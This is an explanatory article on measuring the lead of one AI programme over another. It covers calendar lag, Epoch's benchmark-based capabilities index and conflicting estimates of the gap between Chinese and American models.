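# Estimating how far one AI programme is ahead of another, and what the lead is worth

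## What it means to be months ahead in AI

People who compare AI programmes usually express the gap between them in time. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, reports that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. A programme may be one company, such as OpenAI in the United States or Moonshot in China, or a whole country, whose ability at any date is that of the best model any of its companies has produced. Evidence of ability comes from benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Epoch combines results from many of them into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

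The gap between two AI laboratories usually means the time one needs to match the other's abilities. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) calls this definition "treacherous" because it can refer to several different quantities. Under simple conditions, these quantities all give the same number of months.

### Four measures of a lead

Suppose two programmes, A and B, each gain two points of ability a month on the same scale. On 1 January A is at 100 and B is at 88.

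The *capability gap* is the difference in ability at one moment, measured on some scale. Here it is 12 points. The *calendar lag* is the time since the leader had the follower's present ability. A stood at 88 on 1 July of the previous year, so B's calendar lag is six months. This is what people normally mean by "six months behind", although some writers call it the raw lead or the backward-looking gap. The *forward-looking gap* is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present ability. B will reach 100 on the coming 1 July, so this gap is also six months. The three measures agree because both programmes improve by two points a month and so take six months to gain 12 points.

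*Agreements Have a Clock* (Li Gan, 2026), an economist's model of rival AI programmes, adds the *catch-up time*, which is the number of months the leader could stop for, starting now, and still be ahead. The forward-looking gap is the time B needs to reach A's present position while A is free to carry on, but the catch-up time is measured with A stopped. If B makes its two points a month entirely through its own work, A's halt makes no difference to B, and the catch-up time is also six months. Most followers, however, gain something from the leader by reading its publications, hiring its staff, copying its methods, stealing its secrets or training their models on its models' outputs. This gain is called *diffusion*. Once A has stopped, B has less and less left to learn from it, so B slows down as it approaches, and A stays ahead for longer than six months.

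All of this arithmetic depends on the two programmes moving at the same steady speed. When their speeds differ, the measures give different lengths for the same lead.

Analysts usually use the calendar lag because it is a matter of record, requiring only the follower's present ability and the leader's past ability. To forecast the forward-looking gap, according to scaling01, an analyst has to assume how much computing power and talent the follower will have, how much its own AI will speed up its research, and how fast each of these will grow. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run), starts from the same difficulty. The forward-looking question is often more interesting, but for today's models only the backward-looking question can be answered.

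The forecast and the calendar lag are closely related. When A reaches 100 on 1 January, the time B will take to get there can only be forecast. If B reaches 100 on 1 July, that time is known to be six months, and it is the calendar lag in July. A calendar lag therefore measures how long the follower took to reach a level the leader had already passed. It is weaker evidence of how long the follower will take to make the progress the leader is making now, and weakest when one of the programmes has recently changed speed.

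Real programmes also appear to move in jumps, because outsiders see progress only when a company releases a model. Suppose A releases a model with a score of 84 on 1 May and one with a score of 92 on 1 September, and B releases one with a score of 88 the following 1 January. A has no model with that score. Counting from A's weaker model overstates B's lag at eight months, and counting from the stronger one understates it at four. scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth line through each side's releases and measure the distance in time between the lines, which here is six months. The lines also show whether the gap is growing or shrinking. But the result depends on the shape of curve the analyst picks, and a smooth curve hides a sudden change in either side's pace.

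A lag in months also depends on which tests are used, because a follower can catch up in programming while remaining well behind in mathematics. Nor does the lag measure how many copies of a model each side can run or how fast, which depends on chips. As scaling01 points out, this would matter in an all-out race or a war.

### Computing power, algorithms and the progress multiplier

A programme can be ahead because it has more machines or because it makes better use of them. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a companion to the scenario *AI 2027*, divides AI progress the same way. One part is computing power, or *compute*, which is the amount of calculation that goes into making a model. The other is the algorithms and data that turn compute into ability. *Algorithmic progress* means getting more ability from the same compute.

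*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns (2025)* puts the split into a formula:

Y = F(A × C)

C is the compute that a developer spends on training, A is a multiplier for the quality of its methods, and Y is the resulting ability, which in that work is the length of task a model can complete half the time. F is a smooth function whose exact shape does not matter here. Y depends on the product A × C, called *effective compute*. If a programme quadruples its training compute and its new methods are three times as efficient, its effective compute grows twelvefold, and it reaches the ability that twelve times the compute would have produced with the old methods. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, likewise defines the effective-compute difference between two models as the factor by which compute would have had to grow to match the stronger model without any new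 algorithms.

A lead that consists mostly of better methods is more exposed to copying than one that consists mostly of chips. Methods are knowledge, which can spread in many ways. Chips are physical goods that a company has to buy, house and power, and that a government can stop at the border.

The two parts are not independent, though, because developers find better algorithms by running experiments, and experiments need compute. The same work on compute slowdowns has a second formula for this:

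dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left side is the speed at which methods improve, E is the compute used for experiments, and β and λ are positive constants. Dividing both sides by A shows that the percentage growth of A rises with E and falls as A gets larger. Because improvements become harder to find, a programme has to keep adding compute for experiments to maintain a steady rate of improvement. An advantage in chips can therefore become an advantage in methods.

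AI now helps researchers find better algorithms, and forecasters need a number for how much it helps. Kokotajlo and Lifland call theirs the AI R&D *progress multiplier*, which is how many times faster algorithmic progress runs with AI help than without it. A multiplier of 1 means AI makes no difference. At 1.5, a week of research with AI yields as much algorithmic progress as 1.5 weeks without it, so a year with AI yields 18 months' worth.

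The comparison is between two versions of the same project, both pursuing better algorithms, one with the help of AI and one without. Neither may add much compute. The version without AI may still use AI systems as raw material, for instance to generate training data or as the subject of an experiment, but it may not use them to choose or code the experiments or to improve the training process. Kokotajlo and Lifland allow this version no AI systems from after 2024 and otherwise give it the staff and machines it would have had if past trends had continued.

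No company runs such a twin of itself, so every progress multiplier is an estimate. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated theirs by reasoning about the steps of research and surveying AI researchers.

The multiplier applies only to algorithms. Suppose that compute and algorithms each supply half of the growth in a programme's effective compute. A multiplier of 1.5 speeds up only the algorithmic half, so the programme's effective compute grows 1.25 times as fast. METR asked forecasters about a broader measure, which counts growth from more chips as well as from better methods. It asked whether, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by as large a factor as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. That would fit a year of the earlier progress into four months.

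Progress multipliers affect leads because they change how fast each programme advances. If A's AI gives it a multiplier of 1.5 and B's AI gives it 1.2, A's algorithms will improve faster than B's even if the two have equal staff and machines. The relevant AI is the best one a company's own researchers can use, which may not have been released to the public.

### What outsiders can and cannot see

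Outsiders can measure a lead using released models, their release dates and their scores, but they mostly can't see what companies have built and not yet released. The delay before release can be long. According to scaling01, Anthropic's employees had access to a model named Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. The company announced it on 7 April, for selected organisations only. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, which scores about the same on Epoch's index, to the public. A follower that reached that level on 1 January 2027 would have a calendar lag of about ten months from the first date, almost nine from the second and less than seven from the third. scaling01 used the April date, partly because the February version may not have been the same model and partly because outsiders don't know when other companies' models came into internal use. Using the same kind of date for every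 model is sensible, but the size of the error remains unknown.

Release dates understate a lead only when the leader holds its models back for longer than the follower does, and the error is the difference between the two delays. If each company kept every model to itself for three months, release dates would give the right lag. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* applies this reasoning to Epoch's seven-month figure. OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their most capable models internal for months, whereas Chinese laboratories tend to release theirs quickly, so the article adds about two months to the American lead. The two months are a personal estimate, and the evidence on how long Chinese laboratories wait is thin.

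The correction may have grown since. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources for the news site Axios. According to Business Today's account of that report, *Stop training new models*, the two companies' unreleased models are far more capable than their public ones. Some results from unreleased models are public. An unreleased version of Claude helped a mathematician present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that dates from 1859, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce proofs for hundreds of mathematical problems. These results are good evidence that stronger models exist, but they come without benchmark scores or completion dates, so an analyst cannot place the models on a scale or use the results to measure a lead in months.

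Safety precautions may lengthen the delays further. OpenAI has added requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic has said that it may hold models back even at a commercial cost. If releases did slow, the American companies would appear from the public record to be slowing down and their rivals catching up, even if internal work continued at full speed.

### Who uses estimates of a lead

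Estimates of the American lead over China are used in the US debate on export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips and the tools for making them. Kyle Chan, in written testimony to a House committee, put Chinese models behind American ones "by several months or more". Chhabra (2025), who testified for Anthropic before a Senate committee, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Anthropic has since argued for protecting the American lead in compute in an essay on where the two countries might stand in 2028. The company competes with Chinese developers and would gain from tighter controls, which is a reason to check its reasoning but not to dismiss it. Export controls slow the follower's future progress, so they lengthen the forward-looking gap before they affect the calendar lag.

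Proposals to slow AI development depend on how long a rival would take to catch up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower gains in capability so that work on preventing risks could keep up. He insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. *How to pace the US frontier*, by AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, puts the American lead at four to eight months as a calendar lag. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because much of its progress comes from American models and algorithms. The group concludes that the United States could slow down for a while on its own. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* favours enlarging the lead,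 so that the country has more time to manage risks and a stronger position in negotiations.

The 2024 essay *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of Situational Awareness, argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would bring a decisive military advantage, and that every month of lead would also matter for safety. The capability gap matters more to a military planner than the lead in months, because two armed forces would fight with whatever each had on the same day. A six-month lead might make little difference if progress were slow, but a great deal if it were very fast.

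## Epoch's index and the gap between American and Chinese models

No single benchmark can measure a calendar lag for long. Early models score near zero on the hardest benchmarks, recent models score near the maximum on old ones, and many pairs of models have never taken the same benchmark. Epoch built the ECI to get around these problems by accounting for differences in difficulty between benchmarks.

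### From benchmark scores to one number

The statistics come from schools. *Item response theory* lets examiners compare students who sat different papers, by estimating at the same time how able each student is and how hard each paper is. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out the version for AI models. Each model m has an ability C_m, which is its ECI. Each benchmark b has a difficulty D_b, on the same scale as ability, and a slope α_b. The formula for the score that the model should get is

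expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b × (C_m − D_b)))

When ability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero and the expected score is 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score moves away from 50% as ability rises above or falls below difficulty.

Two benchmarks of equal difficulty show the effect of the slope. WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI one of 0.21. A model with an ECI of 150 is 4.6 points above that difficulty, so its expected score on WeirdML is 1/(1 + e^(−0.08 × 4.6)), or 59%. On ARC-AGI it should score 72%. A model at 140 should get 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 points of ability on WeirdML but only 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates models near its own difficulty sharply, but is of little use for comparing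 much weaker or much stronger models, because they all score near 0% or 100%.

The formula can also be used to estimate a model's ability from its score. A model that scores p on a benchmark should have an ability of D_b + ln(p/(1 − p))/α_b, so 72% on ARC-AGI suggests an ECI of about 150. But each benchmark gives a slightly different estimate, and nobody knows the difficulties and slopes in advance. Epoch therefore estimates abilities, difficulties and slopes together, looking for the values that best reproduce the whole table of scores. This is possible because some models were tested on both old and new benchmarks, which links the difficulties of the two. The fit does not use release dates, companies or computing power.

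The first version (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*) used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula accounted for about 81% of the variation between models. The current index covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Epoch runs 13 of these benchmarks itself, takes 32 from outside leaderboards, and uses developers' reported scores for the other 14, which are mostly older tests. A model needs at least four scores to get an ECI. If it has several scores on one benchmark from different settings, Epoch keeps the highest. Epoch also rescales the scores so that random guessing counts as zero and faulty questions do not limit the highest possible score.

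The formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding ten to every ability and every difficulty would change no expected score. Neither would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch therefore fixes the scale by convention, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, and an ECI of 157 means nothing on its own. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) describes this as a drawback of combining so many benchmarks, whereas METR's rival measure, the length of task that a model can complete, has a meaning outside the tests. When Epoch launched the index, it reported that five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's task length. At that rate, a gap of eight points means tasks about three times as long.

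### Reading a lag off the index

Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026. In the scores that Epoch AI used for an analysis in September 2026, it has an ECI of 151.0, the highest of any Chinese model at the time of its release. The American record was 150.3 after OpenAI released GPT-5 Pro on 7 October 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro raised it to 153.1 on 18 November. Gemini 3 Pro was therefore the first American model to pass 151.0, and the calendar lag on the day Kimi K2.6 came out was the five months between the two releases.

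The lag then grows by a day every day until a Chinese company sets a new record, when it drops. The figure for a single day can therefore make either side look better than it is. Epoch AI avoids this by calculating the lag for every day from 2023 onwards and averaging the results. For each day, it counts back to the last day on which the best American model was no better than the best Chinese one, and treats scores within one point of each other as equal.

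This is the source of the seven-month average and the range of four to 14 months. The longest lag was behind GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and no Chinese model overtook until May 2024. When Epoch made the calculation, using scores up to December 2025, no Chinese model had yet overtaken OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025.

The September 2026 scores cover models up to mid-August, which is enough to extend the calculation. The table lists each Chinese model that set a national record in 2026, with the first American model to score more than a point above it.

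| Chinese record | Released | ECI | First American model more than a point ahead | Lag on release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | 27 January 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5 (150.0), 7 August 2025 | 5.7 months |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus (Alibaba) | 31 March 2026 | 149.4 | Gemini 3 Pro (153.1), 18 November 2025 | 4.4 months |
| GLM-5.1 (Z.ai) | 7 April 2026 | 150.9 | Gemini 3 Pro (153.1), 18 November 2025 | 4.6 months |
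| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) | 20 April 2026 | 151.0 | Gemini 3 Pro (153.1), 18 November 2025 | 5.0 months |
| Qwen3.7-Max (Alibaba) | 19 May 2026 | 153.6 | GPT-5.2 Pro (155.1), 11 December 2025 | 5.2 months |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 16 July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro (158.6), 5 March 2026 | 4.4 months |

The daily lag averaged six months from 1 January to 1 September 2026, ranging from 4.4 to 7.7 months. That is a little shorter than the average since 2023. Much of the narrowing since mid-July depends on Kimi K3, whose standing other evaluators dispute.

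Epoch AI has also estimated how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, wherever the developers are based. In October 2025 it found an average lag of 3.5 months since 2023, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months, and an average capability gap of seven points. It later quoted the lag as three months. For January to late May 2026, it found a lag of four months and a gap of eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

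### Why eight points came to four months

The May figures do not seem to fit how fast the leading models are improving. Epoch AI drew a straight line through the record-setting models since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Models not trained to do this improved by six points a year, while the line since September 2024 rises by 14. At that rate, eight points should take 8/14 of a year, or 6.9 months, but Epoch reported four months.

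Most of the difference comes from how Epoch AI defines catching up. Benchmark scores are noisy, so Epoch randomly resamples them many times and refits the index each time (a bootstrap), which gives every model a range of possible scores. An open-weight model counts as level with an older closed model if it scores higher in at least 5% of the resamples, so it can qualify even if its best estimate is lower.

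This can move the start of the count by months. In the May scores, Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, had 148.2 and GPT-5 had 150.0, with wide and overlapping error bars. On the best estimates, Kimi K2.5 had not reached GPT-5, so the count starts on 7 August 2025, when GPT-5 appeared, and the lag when Kimi K2.5 was released is 5.7 months. If Kimi K2.5 instead beat GPT-5 in one resample in 20, but beat Gemini 3 Pro in fewer than that, the count would start on 18 November, when Gemini 3 Pro appeared, and the lag would be 2.3 months.

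Epoch also tried a strict rule, which counted an open-weight model as having caught up only if its best estimate was higher than the other model's. This raised the average from four months to six, so the choice of rule accounts for about two months of the three-month discrepancy.

Rounding can explain much of the remaining month, because a true gap of 7.5 points would convert to 6.4 months. Uneven progress can explain more. Dividing by 14 assumes that the leaders improved at a steady pace, but the American record rose by only about three points between the release of o3 in April 2025 and the middle of November, then by more than 11 over the next five months. A follower whose score was in the range the leaders covered during those five months was fewer months behind than the average pace implies, and one whose score was in the range they covered during the slower period was further behind.

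The Chinese figures for 2026 can be used to check the conversion of points into months. From January to the start of September, the American lead averaged 8.2 points, which converts to seven months. Counting from release dates gives 6.3 months with no allowance for noise, and six with Epoch's one-point allowance. The conversion therefore works tolerably well over most of a year. The open-weight figure is so far below the converted one because of the 5% rule.

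The generous rule is defensible because a difference of one or two points may be noise, but it can only shorten the estimated lag, and it makes that estimate depend on how precise the measurements are. If the benchmarks became noisier, the error bars would widen, more old models would count as matched, and the reported lag would shrink without any company having improved anything. Six months is the better estimate of how far behind open-weight models were in early 2026, while four months is closer to the shortest lag the data could support.

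The rule for when a model counts as having caught up also helps to explain why Epoch's two series differ. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, yet Epoch put the Chinese lag at seven months and the open-weight lag at about half that over nearly the same years. Epoch counted a Chinese model as having caught up if it was within one point, and an open-weight model if the difference was not statistically significant. The October study of open-weight models also averaged over levels of ability, while the study of Chinese models averaged over days. In addition, the best open-weight model was not always Chinese. Epoch AI notes that in the summer of 2024 Llama 3.1-405B, from the American company Meta, was on a par with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model, so the open-weight gap closed completely for a time.

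### What the months rest on

The index gives each model one number for ability, though Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number can capture it. They chose the simplest statistical model to see whether it would work, then looked for where it failed. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its overall ability predicted and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests models on images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. An earlier analysis of almost the same data found that a second factor explained much of the remaining variation. Its author used the name "Claudiness" for this combination of strong programming with weak vision and mathematics.

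A country's estimated lag also depends on the mix of benchmarks. Ho and colleagues point out that their method uses each benchmark's average score, so splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight without changing the questions.

Another objection concerns the units. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The essay *General capability* argues that the spacing comes from the modelling assumptions, as it does with IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 need not be the same amount of intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. This is a serious problem for statements about points, including the eight-point gap and the 14 points a year, but it hardly affects the calendar lag. To find when American models passed Kimi K2.6, an analyst needs to know only which models scored higher and when they came out.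 Stretching one part of the scale and squeezing another would not change the order of the models, so the lag in months would stay the same.

*Messier* (2026) provides an outside check on Epoch's ranking. It gathers test results for AI agents from a different mix of benchmarks and fits a simpler item-response model to them. Its ranking of 74 models had a correlation of 0.84 with Epoch's, which is good agreement across a range from weak models to strong ones. But a lag depends on the order of a few closely ranked models near the top, and that order could easily differ between the two rankings even with this correlation.

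Some of the index's errors probably make the gap look smaller than it is. Developers can tune a model to well-known tests, and Epoch AI cites evidence that open-weight models do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, which developers can't prepare for. Epoch also leaves out any model without enough public scores, so the index misses the strongest systems that American companies keep to themselves.

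Release dates are a proxy for when an ability first existed, and even the public record can give two dates for one model. Epoch AI's data list o3 as published on 20 December 2024 and released on 16 April 2025. Epoch counts from the release, but counting from December would have added almost four months to the Chinese lag for as long as o3 was the earliest American model that no Chinese model had matched.

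Uncertainty in a model's score makes its lag in months uncertain too, but not in proportion. An error of a point or two can leave the lag unchanged or add the whole time between two American releases. Kimi K2.6 scores 151.0, with a 90% interval from 149.4 to 152.6. Its lag on release day is five months at either 151.0 or 152.6, because Gemini 3 Pro is the first American model above both scores. At 149.4, the first American model ahead is GPT-5, and the lag is 8.4 months.

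Epoch also refits the index whenever new results arrive, which changes the scores of old models. GPT-5.5 Pro was 7.8 points above Kimi K2.6 in May 2026 and 10.7 points above it by September. Refitting can also change the lag in months. DeepSeek, another Chinese company, released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025. On the September 2026 scores, the first American model ahead of R1 was OpenAI's o1, which came out 34 days earlier, so the lag was about a month. But the shortest lag in Epoch's earlier study was four months, which is possible only if the older scores put an American model from around September 2024 ahead of R1. The most likely candidate is o1-mini, which OpenAI released on 12 September 2024 and which now scores three points below R1.

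## Why DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3 got conflicting estimates

Refitting one index can change a model's estimated lag by months, and switching to another index can change it by more. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its open-weight model V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put it about eight months behind the American frontier, while DeepSeek's own test results implied a lag of about two months. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) compared V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 with closed models released four to seven months earlier, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

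### DeepSeek V4: two months or eight

CAISI ran V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five subjects. The table compares its scores with those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was about two months old at the time, and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5.

| Benchmark | Subject | Questions | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | Public | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench | Software | Private | 44% | 60% | 78% |
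| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | Semi-private | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software | Public | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| GPQA Diamond | Science | Public | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| FrontierScience | Science | Public | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | Public | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | Public | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | Public | 96% | 94% | 99% |

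In PortBench, CAISI's own test, a model must rewrite a working command-line program in another programming language. Its score is the share of hidden checks that the new version passes. The ARC Prize Foundation keeps the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which are "semi-private" because a few outside companies may have seen them.

Like Epoch, CAISI combines the results with item response theory, but it fits individual questions instead of whole benchmarks and gives them all the same slope. On its scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro has 800 points, Opus 4.6 has 999 and GPT-5.5 has 1,260, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 93%. To get a lag in months, CAISI fitted trend lines through each country's record-setting models, and the American line ran roughly eight months ahead. Comparing V4 Pro with the nearest single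 model gives the same lag, because it performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025.

This result depends heavily on the choice of subjects. CAISI weights its five subjects equally and splits each subject's weight equally among its benchmarks. Hacking and abstract reasoning have one benchmark each, so those two tests carry 40% of the weight, and PortBench carries another 10%. V4 Pro is far behind Opus 4.6 only on these three tests, which make up a third of the benchmarks but half of the weight. The three mathematics contests share 20% of the weight and do little to separate the models, which all score above 90% on them.

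DeepSeek's technical report puts V4 Pro level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were both about two months old. DeepSeek could reach that conclusion without misreporting anything, as CAISI's table shows. On six of the nine tests, V4 Pro is ahead of Opus 4.6 or within five percentage points of it, and the other three tests do not appear in DeepSeek's report. CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA Diamond, so it was running the model properly. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb estimated a similar lag of 2.2 months by matching V4 Pro with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the Intelligence Index, which uses a different mix of tests. The index is produced by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models.

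CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, so it could not have dropped the tests on which V4 Pro did well, but the mix may still have been unfair. Outsiders also can't check whether PortBench's tasks suit the way American models tend to work, whether its hidden checks are sound, or whether its cap on tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) hurts a model that reasons at length. CAISI promised a fuller description later. These concerns carry more weight because an American agency was grading a Chinese competitor.

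It doesn't apply equally to all three tests, though. Anyone can download V4 Pro and run it on the hacking test, CTF-Archive-Diamond, and ARC-AGI-2 belongs to an independent foundation. V4 Pro trails Opus 4.6 by 14 points on the first and 17 on the second, although CAISI ran only part of the hacking test on V4 Pro and estimated the rest from its statistical model. This is decent evidence that V4 Pro was further behind than DeepSeek's selection of tests implied. The eight-month estimate is less secure, since it depends on how the tests are weighted and on a test that only CAISI can run.

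### Kimi K3: six weeks or five months

On 16 July 2026, Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which had 2.8 trillion parameters and was by far the largest open-weight model. The next day, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building the visible part of websites). Until then, American officials and executives had taken comfort from estimates that China was six to 12 months behind.

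K3 did much worse elsewhere. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that it got about 39% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, while some American models came close to 90%. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026) lists K3 third on SWE-bench Verified but tenth on the Vals Index, which tests agents on practical work. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Fable 5 on 12. scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 test vision or agentic work, and that none covers hacking, biology or very long inputs.

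Any single figure for K3 has to average over these differences. scaling01 worked out the lag on two indexes and in two ways.

| Index | Compared with the nearest American models | Compared by fitted trend lines |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 1.2 to 1.6 months | 2.9 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 4.4 to 5.3 months | 6.1 months |

On the Intelligence Index, K3 came third, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored just above Claude Opus 4.8, which was 49 days old, and below Fable 5, which was 37 days old, giving the estimates of 1.6 and 1.2 months. On the ECI, K3 fell between GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March. scaling01 calculated K3's ECI as 155.5 from early results. Epoch's September data raised it to 157.3 but left the lower estimate of 4.4 months unchanged.

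Using trend lines lengthens the estimated lag by about a month on either index. On the Intelligence Index, K3 did better than earlier Chinese models had suggested it would, and a line through all the Chinese models gives that jump less weight. But on the ECI, thezvi's *On Kimi K3* notes that K3 was exactly on the Chinese trend.

The choice of index changes the estimated gap by three to four months. Agent tasks and short coding problems, which K3 is good at, carry 58% of the weight in the Intelligence Index. The ECI has no hand-set weights, and its K3 score also drew on FrontierMath, where K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. Doubleword's *Prediction*, a blog post by an AI vendor, reports that across 18 Artificial Analysis measures, open models were just under five months behind on average but only a month or two behind in coding. If both countries' trends continue,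 Chinese models will overtake American ones on the Intelligence Index in late 2027 but never on the ECI.

scaling01's other figure for China, 11 months, is a forecast. It concerns the time Chinese models will take to reach an ECI of 161, the estimated level of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. The Chinese trend line gets there on 7 March 2027. The 11 months run from Anthropic's announcement, so on the day Moonshot announced K3 the remaining wait was less than eight. The 90% range for the arrival date, from late December 2026 to mid-June 2027, allows for uncertainty in the Chinese trend but treats the 161 as exact. scaling01 had converted that number from Anthropic's own version of the index, with a range from 158 to 166. Moonshot has been gaining 13.8 points a year, so each point is worth almost four weeks, and a true score of 166 would add more than four months.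 The Chinese trend is not the only one available, either. Moonshot's own line reaches 161 on 23 December 2026, which would make the gap 8.6 months.

Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, offers an early check. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses another Artificial Analysis scale, the Progress Index, which is meant for comparisons over time. K3.1 Pro scored 337. The first closed model to reach that level was Claude Fable 5.1, released 64 days before K3.1 Pro's weights became public on 4 November. By 3 December, no better open-weight model was available, and the lag had grown to 93 days. K3.1 Pro also scored above Fable 5, which has about the same ECI as Mythos Preview. On this scale, a Chinese model passed that level within seven months of Anthropic's announcement, four months ahead of the central forecast. But Chinese models look closer on the Progress Index than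 on the ECI. Raschka has K3 95 days behind, against more than four months on the ECI. His count starts when the weights became public, somewhat after Moonshot announced the model.

Raschka avoided the Intelligence Index because Artificial Analysis changes its tests between versions, as it did in September 2026. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* put the best open model three points behind the closed leader at the start of that month. Its *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reported that in late November K3.1 Pro had 47 points and Claude Fable 5.2 had 65. Better American models and the new tests both helped widen the gap from three points to 18, but the scores alone do not show how much each contributed.

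### Why a 2.7% lead is not a lag

Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 gave the American lead as a percentage. According to *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026), the best American model in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, was 39 points, or 2.7%, ahead of the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed 2.0, on the website Arena. The lead had been more than 300 points in May 2023.

Visitors to Arena see two answers to the same prompt, without knowing which models wrote them, and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players, in which only the difference between two ratings has a meaning:

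expected share of votes = 1 / (1 + 10^(−difference/400))

For a difference of 39 points, this comes to 55.6%, so voters preferred Opus 4.6 in about five contests out of nine, a real but modest advantage. The 2.7% figure comes from dividing 39 by a rating of roughly 1,450. It doesn't measure that advantage, because the starting point of the ratings is as arbitrary as the ECI's. If Arena added 1,000 to every rating, the 2.7% would fall to 1.6%.

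A percentage gap can also be badly misleading about how many months separate two models, because it contains no dates. In the ratings that IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) published for the last week of November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, and the best Chinese model, still Kimi K3, had 1,488. The gap was again 39 points, or 2.6%. But Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February, had 1,503. An American model more than nine months old was still ahead of every Chinese model on the list, so the calendar lag on these ratings was at least nine months.

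The nine-month estimate is no better as a measure of general ability. On the same board, Opus 4.6 was level with Fable 5.2, a much newer and stronger model, and K3 was level with K3.1 Pro, within the margin of error. Once most answers are good, voters may choose based on style, and the ratings end up close together. Ratings on Arena's separate front-end coding board are still spread out, and K3 fell from first place there in July to 23rd in late November as newer models arrived.

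### Training for the tests and training on the leader

A benchmark overrates a follower that has prepared for it more than the leader has. Much recent training consists of practice tasks that a computer can mark, called *environments*. A developer can buy or build environments that closely resemble a public benchmark, and its model then improves more on the benchmark than on other work of the same kind. According to Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, the leading American companies pay enormous sums for new environments, and followers, often Chinese, buy them later at a steep discount. Its author, who works on open models and so has some reason to favour them, also suspects that the Intelligence Index is somewhat unrepresentative of the true frontier.

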